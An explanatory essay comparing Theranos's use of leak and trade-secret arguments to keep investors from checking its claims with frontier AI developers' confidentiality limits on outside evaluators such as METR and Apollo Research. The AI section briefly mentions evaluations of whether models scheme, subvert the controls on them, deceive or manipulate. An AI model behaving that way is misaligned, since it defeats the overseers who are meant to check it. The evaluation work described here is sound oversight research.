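# Trade secrets and leak risk as reasons to refuse outside monitors: Theranos and frontier AI companies

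## What is the leak argument for keeping outside monitors out?

Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing startup Theranos, did not let the investor Christopher Lucas see the company's financial information. Her reason was that competitors could use leaked information to "crush the company", according to The Irish Times' *Theranos trial exposes investors’ carelessness in dealing with Holmes*. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two developers of the most capable AI models, similarly worried that the outside specialists they were inviting in as evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

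The leak argument is the claim that a company must refuse outsiders access to information, or limit what they publish, because the information could reach competitors or attackers. A company can make this argument against any outside monitor, meaning anyone outside management who checks the company's claims. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the AI companies told Reuters that the material a company most wants to protect can overlap with the material a monitor most needs, and that this can lead to disputes and to redactions, the removal of passages from a report before publication.

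Theranos promised to perform hundreds of diagnostic tests on a few drops of blood from a finger stick. It raised $945 million, and the drugstore chain Walgreens built centres in its stores where customers could order the tests. But the technology did not work. *The Dark Side of Secrecy*, a commentary in the intellectual property publication IPWatchdog, recounts that Theranos had to run most tests on blood drawn with an ordinary syringe, and that its finger-stick tests were dangerously unreliable. The company shut down in 2018. Lucas gave his account of the refusal at Holmes's fraud trial.

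### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The company has information that is valuable because others do not have it.
2. A monitor who sees the information could leak it, on purpose or by accident.
3. A leak would do serious harm.
4. No safeguard, such as a contract or a supervised room, reduces that risk enough.
5. So the company must limit what the monitor sees or what the monitor publishes.

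Holmes spoke of harm to her own company, but the AI companies' argument also covers harm to the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information from the public. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training or of compute, the processing power behind a model. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, gave a parliamentary committee another reason in December, writing that passages cut from one evaluator's report "could accelerate other AI developers". That would be a commercial loss for Anthropic, and anyone who thinks AI development is already moving too fast would count it as a public harm too. It matters which harm a company has in mind, because a loss to shareholders is easier to outweigh than a loss to everybody.

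The possibility of a leak is by itself a weak reason to refuse a monitor. Any engineer could also leak, and companies hire engineers anyway because they need the work done. The argument has to show that the risk from a monitor outweighs the value of the monitor's work, a comparison left implicit in the word "enough" in premise 4. The company bears most of the commercial cost of a leak, while most of the benefit of a check goes to other people, such as the patients who rely on a blood test. A company that makes the comparison alone will therefore tend to demand stricter safeguards than those people would.

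Most of the disagreement is about safeguards. IPWatchdog argues that a company can combine information security with proper oversight, and that most companies do. It cites Apple, which protects products in development with strict confidentiality agreements and then releases them. Among AI evaluators, METR (2026) describes a policy with six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. METR designed these rules mainly to guard against slips in conversation and weaknesses in its computer systems. The rules also limit what a disloyal employee could take, since fewer people know each piece of information, but the policy alone doesn't show how well it has worked in practice.

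Outsiders can't easily dispute this argument, because they would have to see the information to judge whether it is valuable or how much damage a leak would do. Fortune (2018) noted that people in Holmes's industry had criticised Theranos's secrecy from the beginning, and that the company could easily defend it by pointing to competitors and trade secrets.

### What the law protects

U.S. federal law defines "trade secret" broadly. Section 1839 of title 18 of the U.S. Code covers financial, business, scientific, technical, economic and engineering information in any form, written down or not, if it meets two conditions. The owner must have "taken reasonable measures to keep such information secret", and the information must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.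 The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, lists three elements: the information is actually secret, the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it has value because it is secret.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, an archived page from a manual for prosecutors, calls the definition of a trade secret "very broad". A training method, a customer list or the price of a computing contract could qualify. No office examines trade secrets in advance, as a patent office does with inventions. The company applies the label itself, and a court tests it only if there is a lawsuit. An embarrassing fact does not become a trade secret just because the company wants to hide it. Failures are a harder case, since a rival may save a good deal of money by learning what did not work.

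Suppose a small manufacturer has found a cheaper way to make blue paint. It shows the recipe to a safety consultant who has signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids a person to pass on what they learn in confidence. The recipe still meets all three elements of a trade secret. Telling one more person who has promised secrecy does not make it generally known, the NDA is a reasonable measure to protect it, and it is worth as much as before. If the manufacturer had shown the recipe to every visitor without any promise of secrecy, a court might well find that it had not taken reasonable measures.

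Suppose the consultant publishes the recipe in a report. Every paint maker can then read it, so it is no longer secret and the legal protection ends. The manufacturer can sue the consultant for breaking the contract, but that won't make the recipe secret again. If the consultant publishes only the finding that the paint contains no lead, the recipe stays secret and customers still learn what they wanted to know.

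A company therefore does not normally lose a trade secret by showing it to a monitor under a duty of confidence. Trade secrecy is a reason to ask for an NDA, but it gives no legal ground for refusing a monitor who is willing to sign one. The remaining leak argument is practical, since the company can sue only after someone has broken the NDA. If a company believes one leak would put it out of business, damages some years later may look like poor protection.

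### Seeing, taking away and publishing

A company that accepts the leak argument still has to decide what to restrict. It can stop a monitor from seeing the information, taking it away, or publishing conclusions drawn from it. These restrictions have different drawbacks, and a company can impose one without the others.

When the outside evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it an unredacted version that included passages withheld from the public (METR, 2026). Anthropic had marked four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property and the fifth as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It judged that disclosing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's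 understanding of the risk. Readers have to take that judgement on trust, but nobody outside Anthropic could have made it if the company had not let METR read the passages.

The fear about rivals is that an evaluator will take information away. An evaluator can leave with files or notes, and will always remember some of what they saw. Under the Ninth Circuit instruction, facts an employee has memorised on the job may be trade secrets. Several precautions address this risk without stopping the evaluator from looking. According to Reuters, those under discussion in October included having company employees observe evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, lists protocols that include a secure on-site environment and cool-off periods. A cool-off period is ordinarily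 a wait before someone may move to a job that would create a conflict of interest.

A company can restrict publication of the underlying material or of a monitor's conclusions. Anthropic gave METR internal data so that METR could assess how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic redacted some of the information behind the report. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White replied that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

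A contract can also let the company block publication entirely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of their review, although it made no redactions. The terms were narrower for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published about two weeks later. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted text. The leak argument supports a power to redact much better than it supports a veto, because a conclusion such as "the risk is low" gives a rival almost nothing to copy. However, a published conclusion that a certain method works would tell competitors which method to pursue, even with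 every technical detail removed.

### Who the monitors are

Whether a company can keep a monitor out by citing leak risk also depends on the monitor. Monitors differ in what they check, whom they serve and what they can do when a company refuses access.

| Monitor | What the monitor checks | For whom | Power to insist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | Whether the business is worth the price | The investor and any clients | Can keep the money |
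| External evaluator | What an AI model can do, and whether the developer's safety practices work | The public and the developer | Whatever the agreement with the developer grants |
| Financial auditor | Whether the accounts follow accounting standards | Shareholders and lenders | Can decline to approve the accounts |
| Government inspector | Whether a product or practice meets legal requirements | The public | Can demand information by law, and in some fields block a sale |

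Investors have less power when many others want the same shares. Lisa Peterson, who handled investments for Michigan's wealthy DeVos family, testified that she feared Holmes would cut her firm out of the deal if it investigated further, The Irish Times reported.

A drug company, by contrast, must reveal its formulations and test data to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where qualified officials examine them behind closed doors. The company's secrets are kept from its rivals, but it cannot use the risk of a leak as a reason to withhold them from the agency. An IPWatchdog commentary written before Holmes's trial says this approach serves private and public interests fairly well, and that the FDA had not examined the Theranos device because of a legal loophole. The commentary doubts that the approach would work for AI, because officials would find it hard to predict how software that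 keeps changing will behave in the world.

Auditors work to settled standards, and the law requires them to be independent of the companies they audit. Neither is true of AI evaluators. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because the companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. An auditor's signature informs people who never see the ledgers because they know what standard the auditor applied. An evaluator's verdict depends far more on individual judgement, so readers lose more when a company keeps the evidence behind it private to prevent leaks.

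METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has had the widest access of any evaluator so far. Donations fund it, and it discloses that AI companies have also given it access to their models and tokens, the units companies use to measure model use. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access close to what its own technical staff have.

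Apollo Research studies whether AI models scheme against the people who control them. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to work inside OpenAI for four months, within agreed limits on access, to find out whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them or their successors under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter assignment of six weeks on site, reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire is the fourth assessor in OpenAI's programme. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and with the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better.

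All of these organisations are inside the companies by invitation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges adds that under accountants' rules, METR staff would probably have to recuse themselves because of their social ties to AI company employees, which METR discloses. The objection about authority is hard to answer while no law backs the evaluators. Their right to describe their own working conditions does give them modest leverage. Apollo Research made it an essential part of its agreement that it can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work at OpenAI.

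## How did Theranos keep investors from checking its progress?

Theranos seldom needed to cite the risk of leaks to keep investors from checking its progress. Of the six investors in the fraud charges against Elizabeth Holmes, one, Christopher Lucas, testified about a warning that information could leak to competitors. Some of the others heard a different reason or none, and some never pressed for information. Holmes and the company's president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, did give the investors a large amount of material that looked like proof.

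The Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025), which upheld both executives' fraud convictions, names the six investors. The indictment gives the date and amount of the transfer behind each charge.

| Investor | Transfer charged | What the investor could not get | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Eisenman, a former money manager | $99,990 on 30 December 2013 | Sales figures, the price of a share offering, financial information | A duty to retailers in one email, no clear reason in others |
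| Christopher Lucas, Black Diamond Ventures | $5,349,900 on 31 December 2013 | Financial information | A leak could help competitors |
| Bryan Tolbert, Hall Group | $4,875,000 on 31 December 2013 | No refusal reported | None |
| Brian Grossman, PFM Health Sciences | $38,336,632 on 6 February 2014 | Conversations with Walgreens and the insurer UnitedHealthcare | Relations with Walgreens were delicate, and inquiries would look bad |
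| Lisa Peterson, for the DeVos family | $99,999,984 on 31 October 2014 | No refusal reported | None |
| Daniel Mosley, a lawyer | $5,999,997 on 31 October 2014 | Audited financial statements | None reported |

### What the investors asked for

Lucas had been in regular contact with Holmes since 2006. The Irish Times reported that his firm invested about $7 million without seeing Theranos's financial information or examining all of its corporate records, which he told the jury was unusual.

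Theranos had no revenue in 2012 or 2013, according to the Ninth Circuit, and lost $57 million and $92 million in those years. In November 2013 Balwani told Holmes that the company was down to $15 million in cash and was spending up to $2 million a week, so the money would last about two months. Lucas's transfer went out on December 31. A rival who learned this could have hurt Theranos just by telling its partners, so Holmes may have sincerely feared a leak. But a leak would have done harm because it would have shown that the company was in trouble, and investors read accounts to find that out.

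Eisenman asked more persistently than anyone. He and his family had invested nearly $1.2 million in 2006, and in May 2010 he emailed Holmes a list of questions. He recalled her saying that Theranos was selling about 400,000 cartridges in March, the units that carry a blood sample into the machine, at about $80 each, which would be $32 million of sales that month. He asked for April's figures and an estimate for May. In *June quarterly update*, Holmes (2010) replied that Theranos was "now obligated not to disclose" its production volumes and cartridge prices because of deals it was formalising with retailers.

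She was claiming a duty to business partners, and she did not mention competitors or leaks. Companies do sign such terms. However, according to the complaint against Balwani by the US securities regulator, the SEC (2018), the first retail contract dates from July 2010, two months after the email. Theranos may already have signed a confidentiality agreement for the negotiations, but if it had not, the obligation did not yet exist.

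In the same email, Holmes urged Eisenman to reconsider an offer to buy his shares for more than five times what he had paid. He didn't sell, and he continued to write. In July he asked the price at which Theranos had just sold new stock. Holmes (2010), in *Catching Up*, told him that the company had nothing more it could disclose and that answering him was "not an effective use of our time". According to The Irish Times' *Theranos trial*, she then stopped responding. When he contacted a board member in 2012, Holmes took it badly.

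In December 2013 Theranos asked its shareholders to approve, within days, a package of changes that gave Holmes's shares 100 votes each. The package also included a "clarification" of shareholders' inspection rights, which was not explained in the covering memo. Eisenman, who was considering buying more stock, asked for financial information to review. The company replied that it had not circulated any for this transaction. He then asked how large the funding round was and whether any directors were taking part. Balwani (2013), in *Theranos Stockholder Consents for your Signature by this Wednesday 12/18/13*, would not discuss directors or other investors, and reminded him that the price of $15 a share held only until 31 December. Eisenman had talked of investing $1 million, but sent $100,000 the day after Balwani's email.

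By March 2015, Eisenman was complaining that he could not decide rationally whether to sell or hold his shares. Balwani answered that any further reply would come from the company's lawyers. Today's General Counsel's *2000 % ROI Wasn’t Enough For This Cowboy* (2021) reports that Eisenman passed up several chances to sell, including one for about $20 million. His shares ended up worthless. Accepting a buyout would have made him rich, but it would also have removed the shareholder who asked the most questions without Theranos having to answer them.

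Of the six, Grossman investigated most thoroughly. His team sent Theranos questions in seven categories, and at two meetings he asked some of them in several different ways to avoid misunderstanding. He toured the laboratory and the factory. He also interviewed Channing Robertson, a Stanford professor who had helped Holmes start the company and so was hardly an independent source. The Irish Times' *Professional investor tells of being duped by Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes* reports that Grossman then went to a Walgreens store for a blood test without telling Theranos. The staff drew blood from a vein, and the results took more than four hours, much longer than Theranos had led him to expect.

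The SEC alleges that when potential investors took a doctor's order to a store, Holmes had employees remove the tests Theranos could not do from a finger stick. Grossman went unannounced, so no one removed tests from his order, and he found a discrepancy. When he raised it with Balwani, Balwani said the doctor had ordered a highly unusual test.

Grossman also asked to speak to UnitedHealthcare, whose interest in Theranos had impressed him, and to Walgreens. Balwani rejected the UnitedHealthcare request. On Walgreens, he said it "wouldn't look good" for investors to be asking about Theranos, and according to Courthouse News, he also said relations with Walgreens were at a sensitive point. A company may reasonably not want investors calling a nervous partner, but this reason, too, has nothing to do with trade secrets, since Walgreens already knew whatever it would have told Grossman. His fund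 later bought $96 million of Theranos shares.

Mosley was an estate lawyer whose clients included the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, a Theranos director. In 2014 he asked for audited financial statements, never received any, and invested anyway. Yet he had enough bargaining power to change the share agreement. BloombergQuint's *Holmes Met Ultra-Rich Backers Through Kissinger’s Lawyer* describes a term that let the board set a value on any shareholder's stock and force that person out at that price. Mosley objected, and Theranos dropped the term for him and his clients. He could have used the same bargaining power to make audited accounts a condition of the investment.

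Holmes did not have to refuse Peterson anything. Peterson told the jury that Holmes was "hand-picking five or six private families" and that Peterson's firm took care not to upset Holmes, according to Bloomberg (2021). Peterson did not visit a Walgreens testing centre, telephone anyone at Walgreens or hire outside experts. Tolbert's firm also invested without understanding in detail the technology or Theranos's work with drug companies and the military. Fear of losing a place in the deal can discourage investors from asking questions even if the company gives them no reason not to ask, and it would do so equally well if the company had no secrets.

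Holmes also chose which investors to approach. Peterson understood that she preferred wealthy families because large investment firms might press her to take the company public. Many founders want investors who are willing to wait for a return, and that alone is not suspicious. But this choice meant that much of the money came from people with less experience examining medical technology companies than a specialist fund would have.

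### The demonstrations

According to the SEC complaint, Theranos usually pitched investors with a meeting with Holmes, a demonstration of the technology and a binder of documents. In the demonstration, a technician pricked the visitor's finger in a room with a Theranos machine. The machine was either the Edison, a small analyser that the company used for some patient tests, or the miniLab, a later model that it never used on patients.

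Former employees testified that during demonstrations the machine ran a "null protocol", a routine that made it appear to be working while it tested nothing. Staff secretly ran some of the visitors' samples on other manufacturers' machines. Project manager Daniel Edlin received a 2013 email, copied to Holmes, instructing him to change or remove certain results from demonstrations, according to CBS News' *Theranos Trial*. Edlin testified that on at least one occasion the company had programmed the devices to hide failures, according to *Theranos' Test Demo Hid Failures From Investors, Jury Told* (Atkins, 2021).

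The Almanac summarised the more innocent account Edlin gave under cross-examination. He said the null protocol was for guests who wanted to see the machine without having blood drawn. He added that taking samples to the laboratory matched what would happen to customers at Walgreens, and that a Wall Street Journal reporter had openly described the same procedure. Asked whether anyone was trying to deceive visitors, Edlin replied "Of course not." His explanation is plausible for guests who gave no blood, but it doesn't cover the visitors the Ninth Circuit describes, who gave a sample and believed the machine in front of them was testing it.

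Even taken at face value, some of these demonstrations tested very little. The media owner Rupert Murdoch never received the results of his demonstration test and asked Holmes about them. Cheri DeVos had her blood tested during her family's visit in 2014, and Peterson did not think DeVos ever got her results. The family had talked of investing $50 million, but doubled that amount after four or five hours at Theranos, where Holmes mentioned that other families were putting in $100 million.

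A suspicious visitor who sent a second sample to a hospital laboratory and compared the results could easily have missed the deception, because Theranos's result may well have been right if it had used a good commercial machine. To learn which machine had produced the result, the visitor would have had to follow the sample out of the room.

Theranos tried to hide the other manufacturers' machines. Investors alleged in a lawsuit that the company had bought commercial laboratory equipment through shell companies (Morris, 2017). The SEC alleges that Balwani had laboratory staff use code names for these machines in their computer systems so that even other employees would not know about them.

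Theranos developed 300 assays, or tests for particular substances, that could run on small samples, but only twelve ever ran on the Edison. The company offered patients more than 200 tests. According to the SEC complaint, it ran about 50 to 60 of these on commercial machines that its engineers had modified to take finger-stick samples, and for the remaining hundred or more it used the same kind of equipment as any other laboratory or sent the samples out. Holmes had told Grossman that Theranos could do more than a thousand tests and match everything its two biggest competitors offered.

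Theranos could have given an investor the number twelve without revealing how any of its tests worked. A competitor might have been interested in the number, but could not have built anything with it.

### The drug companies' reports

Two large drug companies had looked at Theranos years before most of this money came in. In 2008, Shane Weber, a director of diagnostics at Pfizer, read a study by Theranos, looked at its patents, spoke to Holmes by phone and followed up by email, according to BioSpace's *Pfizer Scientist*. In his memo he called the company's answers to his technical questions "oblique, deflective or evasive" and recommended that Pfizer stop working with it. BloombergQuint's *Elizabeth Holmes’s Push for Theranos Approval Drew Harsh Pfizer Response* reports that Holmes's lawyers considered the memo so harsh that it would be unfair for the jury to hear about it.

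Constance Cullen evaluated Theranos's technology for Schering-Plough in 2009. She found Holmes "cagey" at a meeting held to examine the company's claims, and Cullen later stopped answering Holmes's emails. Schering-Plough never reached a conclusion about whether the method worked.

Walgreens received favourable reports bearing the logos of Pfizer and Schering-Plough, which Holmes described as the drug companies' own independent validation. Theranos had written the Pfizer report itself and sent it to Pfizer in 2008, hoping for an investment. Holmes later emailed the same document to Walgreens with a Pfizer logo on it, as Courthouse News reported from Weber's testimony. The Almanac describes a version of the Schering-Plough report that Theranos sent to Cullen in December 2009, which called its results accurate and precise. The version that reached Walgreens a few months later carried a Schering-Plough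 logo and called them more accurate and precise than the best existing methods. Holmes admitted that she had added the logos herself.

These documents helped persuade investors. The binder that Holmes gave Mosley claimed that 10 of the 15 largest drug companies had "comprehensively validated" Theranos, according to NBC Chicago. Peterson told the jury that the Pfizer report weighed heavily in the DeVos family's decision, because a large company had apparently written it and it "validated everything Holmes was telling us", Courthouse News reported. A report from Pfizer's scientists would be an excellent substitute for hiring experts, but only if those scientists had written it.

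Weber and Cullen did not need access to Theranos's secrets to reach their judgements. They asked specific questions, did not get specific answers, and lost interest. A drug company also lost very little by turning down one small supplier, whereas Peterson believed she was competing for a place among Theranos's investors.

But better questions would not necessarily have been enough. Grossman's team knew both finance and health care, and asked dozens of questions. Weber and Cullen had received evasive answers, which an expert can recognise. When Grossman asked what the technology could do, Theranos gave a clear, direct and false answer, that there were "no limitations". An investor can catch a founder's evasion by questioning the company, but needs a source that the company doesn't control to catch a fluent lie.

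### The board and the forecasts

Theranos's directors included several famous former officials. One of Grossman's colleagues replied "Wowsy" to the list in an email that came out at the trial. A board's job is to supervise management on behalf of shareholders, so investors could suppose that people with reputations to lose had already examined the company.

Mosley's case shows how little basis that assumption may have had. Kissinger, already a Theranos director, asked Mosley, a lawyer, to study the company and give his opinion. Mosley read news stories and what Holmes sent him, and wrote an enthusiastic memo. He then introduced Holmes to his clients the Waltons, the Coxes and the DeVoses. According to BloombergQuint, he helped bring in $370 million of investment. Kissinger relied on Mosley, who relied on the company's documents, and both men's involvement reassured the families. Adding more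 distinguished people did not add a check, because none of them had tested the machine.

Theranos gave investors financial forecasts instead of accounts. NBC Bay Area reported that Theranos showed Peterson projected revenue of $140 million for 2014 and $990 million for 2015, and that she did not know the company had earned nothing in the two previous years. Grossman testified that Holmes and Balwani had told him of $200 million in revenue from the Department of Defense. According to the SEC complaint, Theranos's total income from three defence contracts was about $300,000.

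A wrong forecast is not a fraud, but Theranos's revenue projections for 2014 were so close to the present that they amounted to claims about it. When Balwani gave them to investors that October, he expressed confidence in them partly because more than nine months of the year had passed. The projections included $46 million from hospitals and $40 million from services to drug companies by the end of December. The SEC alleges that Theranos had no revenue from either and took in little more than $100,000 in the whole year.

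Other outsiders got very different numbers. In the same month, Balwani told potential insurers that Theranos was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. A valuation firm that Theranos had hired assumed revenue of about $1 million for the year. Fear of leaks did not stop the company from giving discouraging figures to outsiders whose services it needed, so that fear cannot explain why investors received a forecast more than a hundred times higher than the valuation firm's.

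### Whether the investors were careless

Holmes's lawyers argued that the investors were sophisticated and had failed to make proper checks. Lance Wade, who cross-examined several of them, asked Peterson whether she was familiar with the concept of due diligence, the checking that investors normally do before they buy. He pointed out that Theranos stated on its website that it ran the Walgreens samples at its own laboratory, not in the stores. The supposed Pfizer report had Theranos's address at the bottom of every page, but Peterson said she did not recognise the address.

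The defence made similar points about the other investors. Mosley conceded that he had never directly asked Holmes whether a drug company wrote the validation report. Wade showed Grossman a press release that mentioned samples taken by traditional methods as well as from a finger. Courthouse News reported that Eisenman had signed a document in 2010 warning that Theranos was an early-stage company that carried immense risk, and that he dismissed it as boilerplate. He also agreed that he had no "legal right" to the information he kept requesting, according to The Almanac.

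The defence produced an email in which Balwani claimed to have told Eisenman, before Eisenman bought more stock in 2013, that he would get no updates and should not invest. Eisenman called that claim ridiculous. Balwani emailed him wiring instructions on Christmas Day that year and declined to answer his questions four days later. The emails don't show whether Balwani gave that warning, because the two had also spoken by telephone.

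The investors replied that checking could not have protected them from false information. "We were relying on what we were told," Peterson said, in testimony quoted by Financial Advisor. She objected to Wade measuring her sophistication when Theranos had not given her complete information. Grossman had seen for himself that Theranos sometimes drew blood from a vein. In answer to the point about the press release, he said that he would never have invested if he had known that the company was diluting samples and running them on modified versions of ordinary machines.

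Grossman's answer is hard to rebut, because most of the public facts that Wade listed were irrelevant. The website revealed where Theranos tested the blood but not whose machines it used, and the press release revealed only how it sometimes drew the blood. An investor who had read both closely would still have believed that Theranos had a working analyser for hundreds of tests. The exception is the address on the Pfizer report, which gave anyone who noticed it good reason to telephone Pfizer, where an honest answer from Weber could have settled the matter.

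The defence has a stronger argument about the calls that Peterson never made. In August 2014, Theranos and Walgreens discussed cutting the next year's expansion from 500 stores to 200, according to the SEC complaint. Walgreens was unhappy partly because so many customers were having blood drawn from a vein. Two months later, Holmes told Peterson that Theranos would open in 900 Walgreens stores in 2015. A frank conversation with someone at Walgreens that October would probably have exposed the discrepancy without revealing any trade secrets.

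The same call to Walgreens might have misled Grossman, because a partner's reference is only as reliable as the partner's own checks. He was deciding around the turn of the year, just after the chain had agreed to pay Theranos part of a $100 million fee early. Walgreens executives had also watched demonstrations and believed in the machine. Holmes's lawyers got Wade Miquelon, the chain's former finance chief, to admit that he did not know whether Walgreens had had a Theranos device in its offices for testing before it signed up.

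Wade asked Grossman why his fund had invested after Balwani kept him away from Walgreens and UnitedHealthcare. Grossman replied that he had been restricted to Theranos and had to rely on it for all his information. His answer explains how the deception succeeded, but not why he accepted the restriction when his fund could have declined to invest. After newspaper stories in 2015 and 2016 exposed the company's problems, the fund hired a private detective, who confirmed many of the details.

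## Did the trade-secret explanation hold up in court?

At her trial, Elizabeth Holmes said she hid Theranos's use of other manufacturers' machines from investors because Theranos had altered some of them to test small samples, and Siemens, which made the originals, could have copied the alterations. This explanation is plausible for the altered machines. But at least a hundred of the tests Theranos sold didn't use an altered machine, and the charges against Holmes concerned what she said as well as what she left out.

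### What Holmes told the jury

Holmes gave this account on 23 November 2021, her third day on the stand. She said that in 2013 Theranos was struggling with the number of blood samples coming back to its central laboratory. Its own analyser, the Edison, processed one test for one patient at a time, according to the summary of a former laboratory associate's testimony in the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Erika Cheung Testimony & Transcripts*. Theranos therefore modified commercial machines such as the Siemens ADVIA to run finger-stick samples.

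*Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes owns key allegations during testimony in criminal trial* (Cohen, 2021) reports that Holmes admitted she had not explicitly told investors or Walgreens executives about these machines. She said she was following advice from the company's lawyers. "If we disclosed that information, we would lose trade secret protection," she told the jury, adding that Siemens had more engineers and far more resources. Fortune's *Theranos founder testifies her deception was for legitimate business reasons* quotes her as saying the advice was to keep the invention confidential "so Theranos would have the chance to profit off that invention".

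Theranos did not tell the supermarket chain Safeway, another retail partner, either. Holmes said of the modifications, according to Courthouse News, that "we believed we would be put out of business if people found out". Her statement resembles the warning Christopher Lucas remembered.

Holmes said she did tell some outsiders. She said she had taken the matter to the whole board, which assured her that secrecy was the right course. She also testified that Theranos had told the FDA about the modified machines, and that the agency had assured Theranos it would protect the company's trade secrets.

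Two weeks later, under cross-examination, Holmes conceded that she had not told investors about the modified machines, but she defended how the company had protected its intellectual property (Atkins, 2021, *Holmes Defends Theranos' 'Aggressive' IP Protection At Trial*).

### Whether there was a secret to protect

The modifications may well have been a trade secret in the legal sense. A way to run a finger-stick sample on a machine that laboratories already owned would have interested any company selling such machines, especially Siemens. Theranos also worked hard to keep rivals from learning about the modifications.

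The secret's value is harder to judge. Part of the method was diluting the samples, an ordinary laboratory technique that an expert might have thought of independently. Federal inspectors later found quality-control failures in patient tests from the modified machines, which makes the invention look less impressive than Holmes described. However, the law protects potential as well as actual value, and Holmes may have believed in 2013 that her engineers had achieved something important.

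Holmes wanted to hide that the modified machines existed, as well as how they worked. This made some commercial sense, because a Siemens engineer who heard that someone was running finger-stick samples on an ADVIA would have known that it could be done and had a good idea where to start.

### Whether Theranos could have shared it in confidence

Holmes was wrong if she meant that telling Walgreens or an investor in confidence would have ended the legal protection. Theranos was well prepared to share the secret that way. According to IPWatchdog, it obtained non-disclosure agreements from everyone who came into contact with the company and enforced them vigorously. Holmes also testified that she had told the FDA and the board, which by the same reasoning would already have ended the protection.

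Holmes could fairly have answered that sharing secrets with an investor is riskier than sharing them with the FDA. Federal employees commit a crime if, without legal authority, they disclose trade secrets they learn at work, while a company whose investor breaks an NDA usually has to sue. Theranos also had dozens of investors and would have had to trust all of them.

That is a decent argument for telling investors little about how the modifications worked. It is a much weaker argument for withholding information from Walgreens, a single partner whose customers were getting the results. Theranos could have told Walgreens in confidence that it ran many of the tests on adapted commercial machines, and kept the engineering details secret. Walgreens could then have decided whether it still wanted the partnership.

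### Whether it covered the unmodified machines

The trade-secret defence barely applies to the tests that Theranos ran on unmodified machines, because the ordinary use of a Siemens machine was not a secret that Siemens could steal from Theranos.

A competitor might still have wanted to know how much of its work Theranos did on standard equipment. It could have told customers that Theranos was, for most purposes, a conventional laboratory. But this would have hurt Theranos only because customers and investors believed otherwise.

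Theranos could have told investors that most of its test menu did not run on its own device, and refused to discuss the rest. Holmes might have argued that admitting to any commercial machines would lead people to ask about the modified ones. It might have, but Theranos could have declined to answer.

### Whether it excused false statements

Holmes faced charges of wire fraud, the use of electronic communications, such as a bank transfer, in a scheme to obtain money by deception. The prosecution had to prove that she intended to deceive. The trade-secret explanation could have helped her most on this point, because someone who stays silent on a lawyer's advice, honestly believing that she is protecting an invention, may not intend to cheat anyone.

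But investors said Holmes and Balwani had done more than stay silent. Several testified that the two executives had led them to believe Theranos ran its tests only on machines it had made itself. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023), the prosecution's account of the case on appeal, the two claimed that a single Theranos analyser could run any test a conventional laboratory could. Holmes could have followed the advice she described, to keep an invention confidential, without saying anything about how many tests the analyser ran.

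In closing arguments, prosecutors answered that a company's right to keep a secret does not permit it to make false statements. I think that is right, and the difference matters to investors. An investor who hears "we can't tell you that" knows something is missing and can ask for a lower price or decline to invest. Grossman had no such warning, because he heard that Theranos's technology had no limitations.

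The defence also did not address most of the case. The Ninth Circuit sorts the alleged false statements into seven categories, and only one is specifically about other manufacturers' machines. Fear of Siemens may help explain the staged demonstrations, but it cannot explain the drug company logos, the revenue figures or the claims about Walgreens.

Trade secrecy also cannot explain what Holmes said about the armed forces, since she could have kept quiet about any confidential work. In a recorded call in December 2013, she told investors that Theranos had been "doing a lot of work for special operations command" in remote areas. James Mattis, a retired general who sat on the Theranos board, testified that the military never put the Edison into the field or used it to treat anyone on the battlefield.

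Holmes's lawyers had better evidence that she believed in the technology's future. The Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Elizabeth A. Holmes — Direct (Continued)* (2021) records her testimony that in 2010 the company's scientists led her to think a planned device, System 4.0, could run any test. She acknowledged that much work remained. Theranos never used that device on patients, so even if her confidence in it was sincere, it did not make her statements about existing technology true.

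### The verdicts

Holmes and Balwani had separate trials, each lasting nearly four months. The Ninth Circuit gives the outcome of every count.

| Count | Charge | Holmes | Balwani |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conspiracy to defraud investors | Guilty | Guilty |
| 2 | Conspiracy to defraud patients | Not guilty | Guilty |
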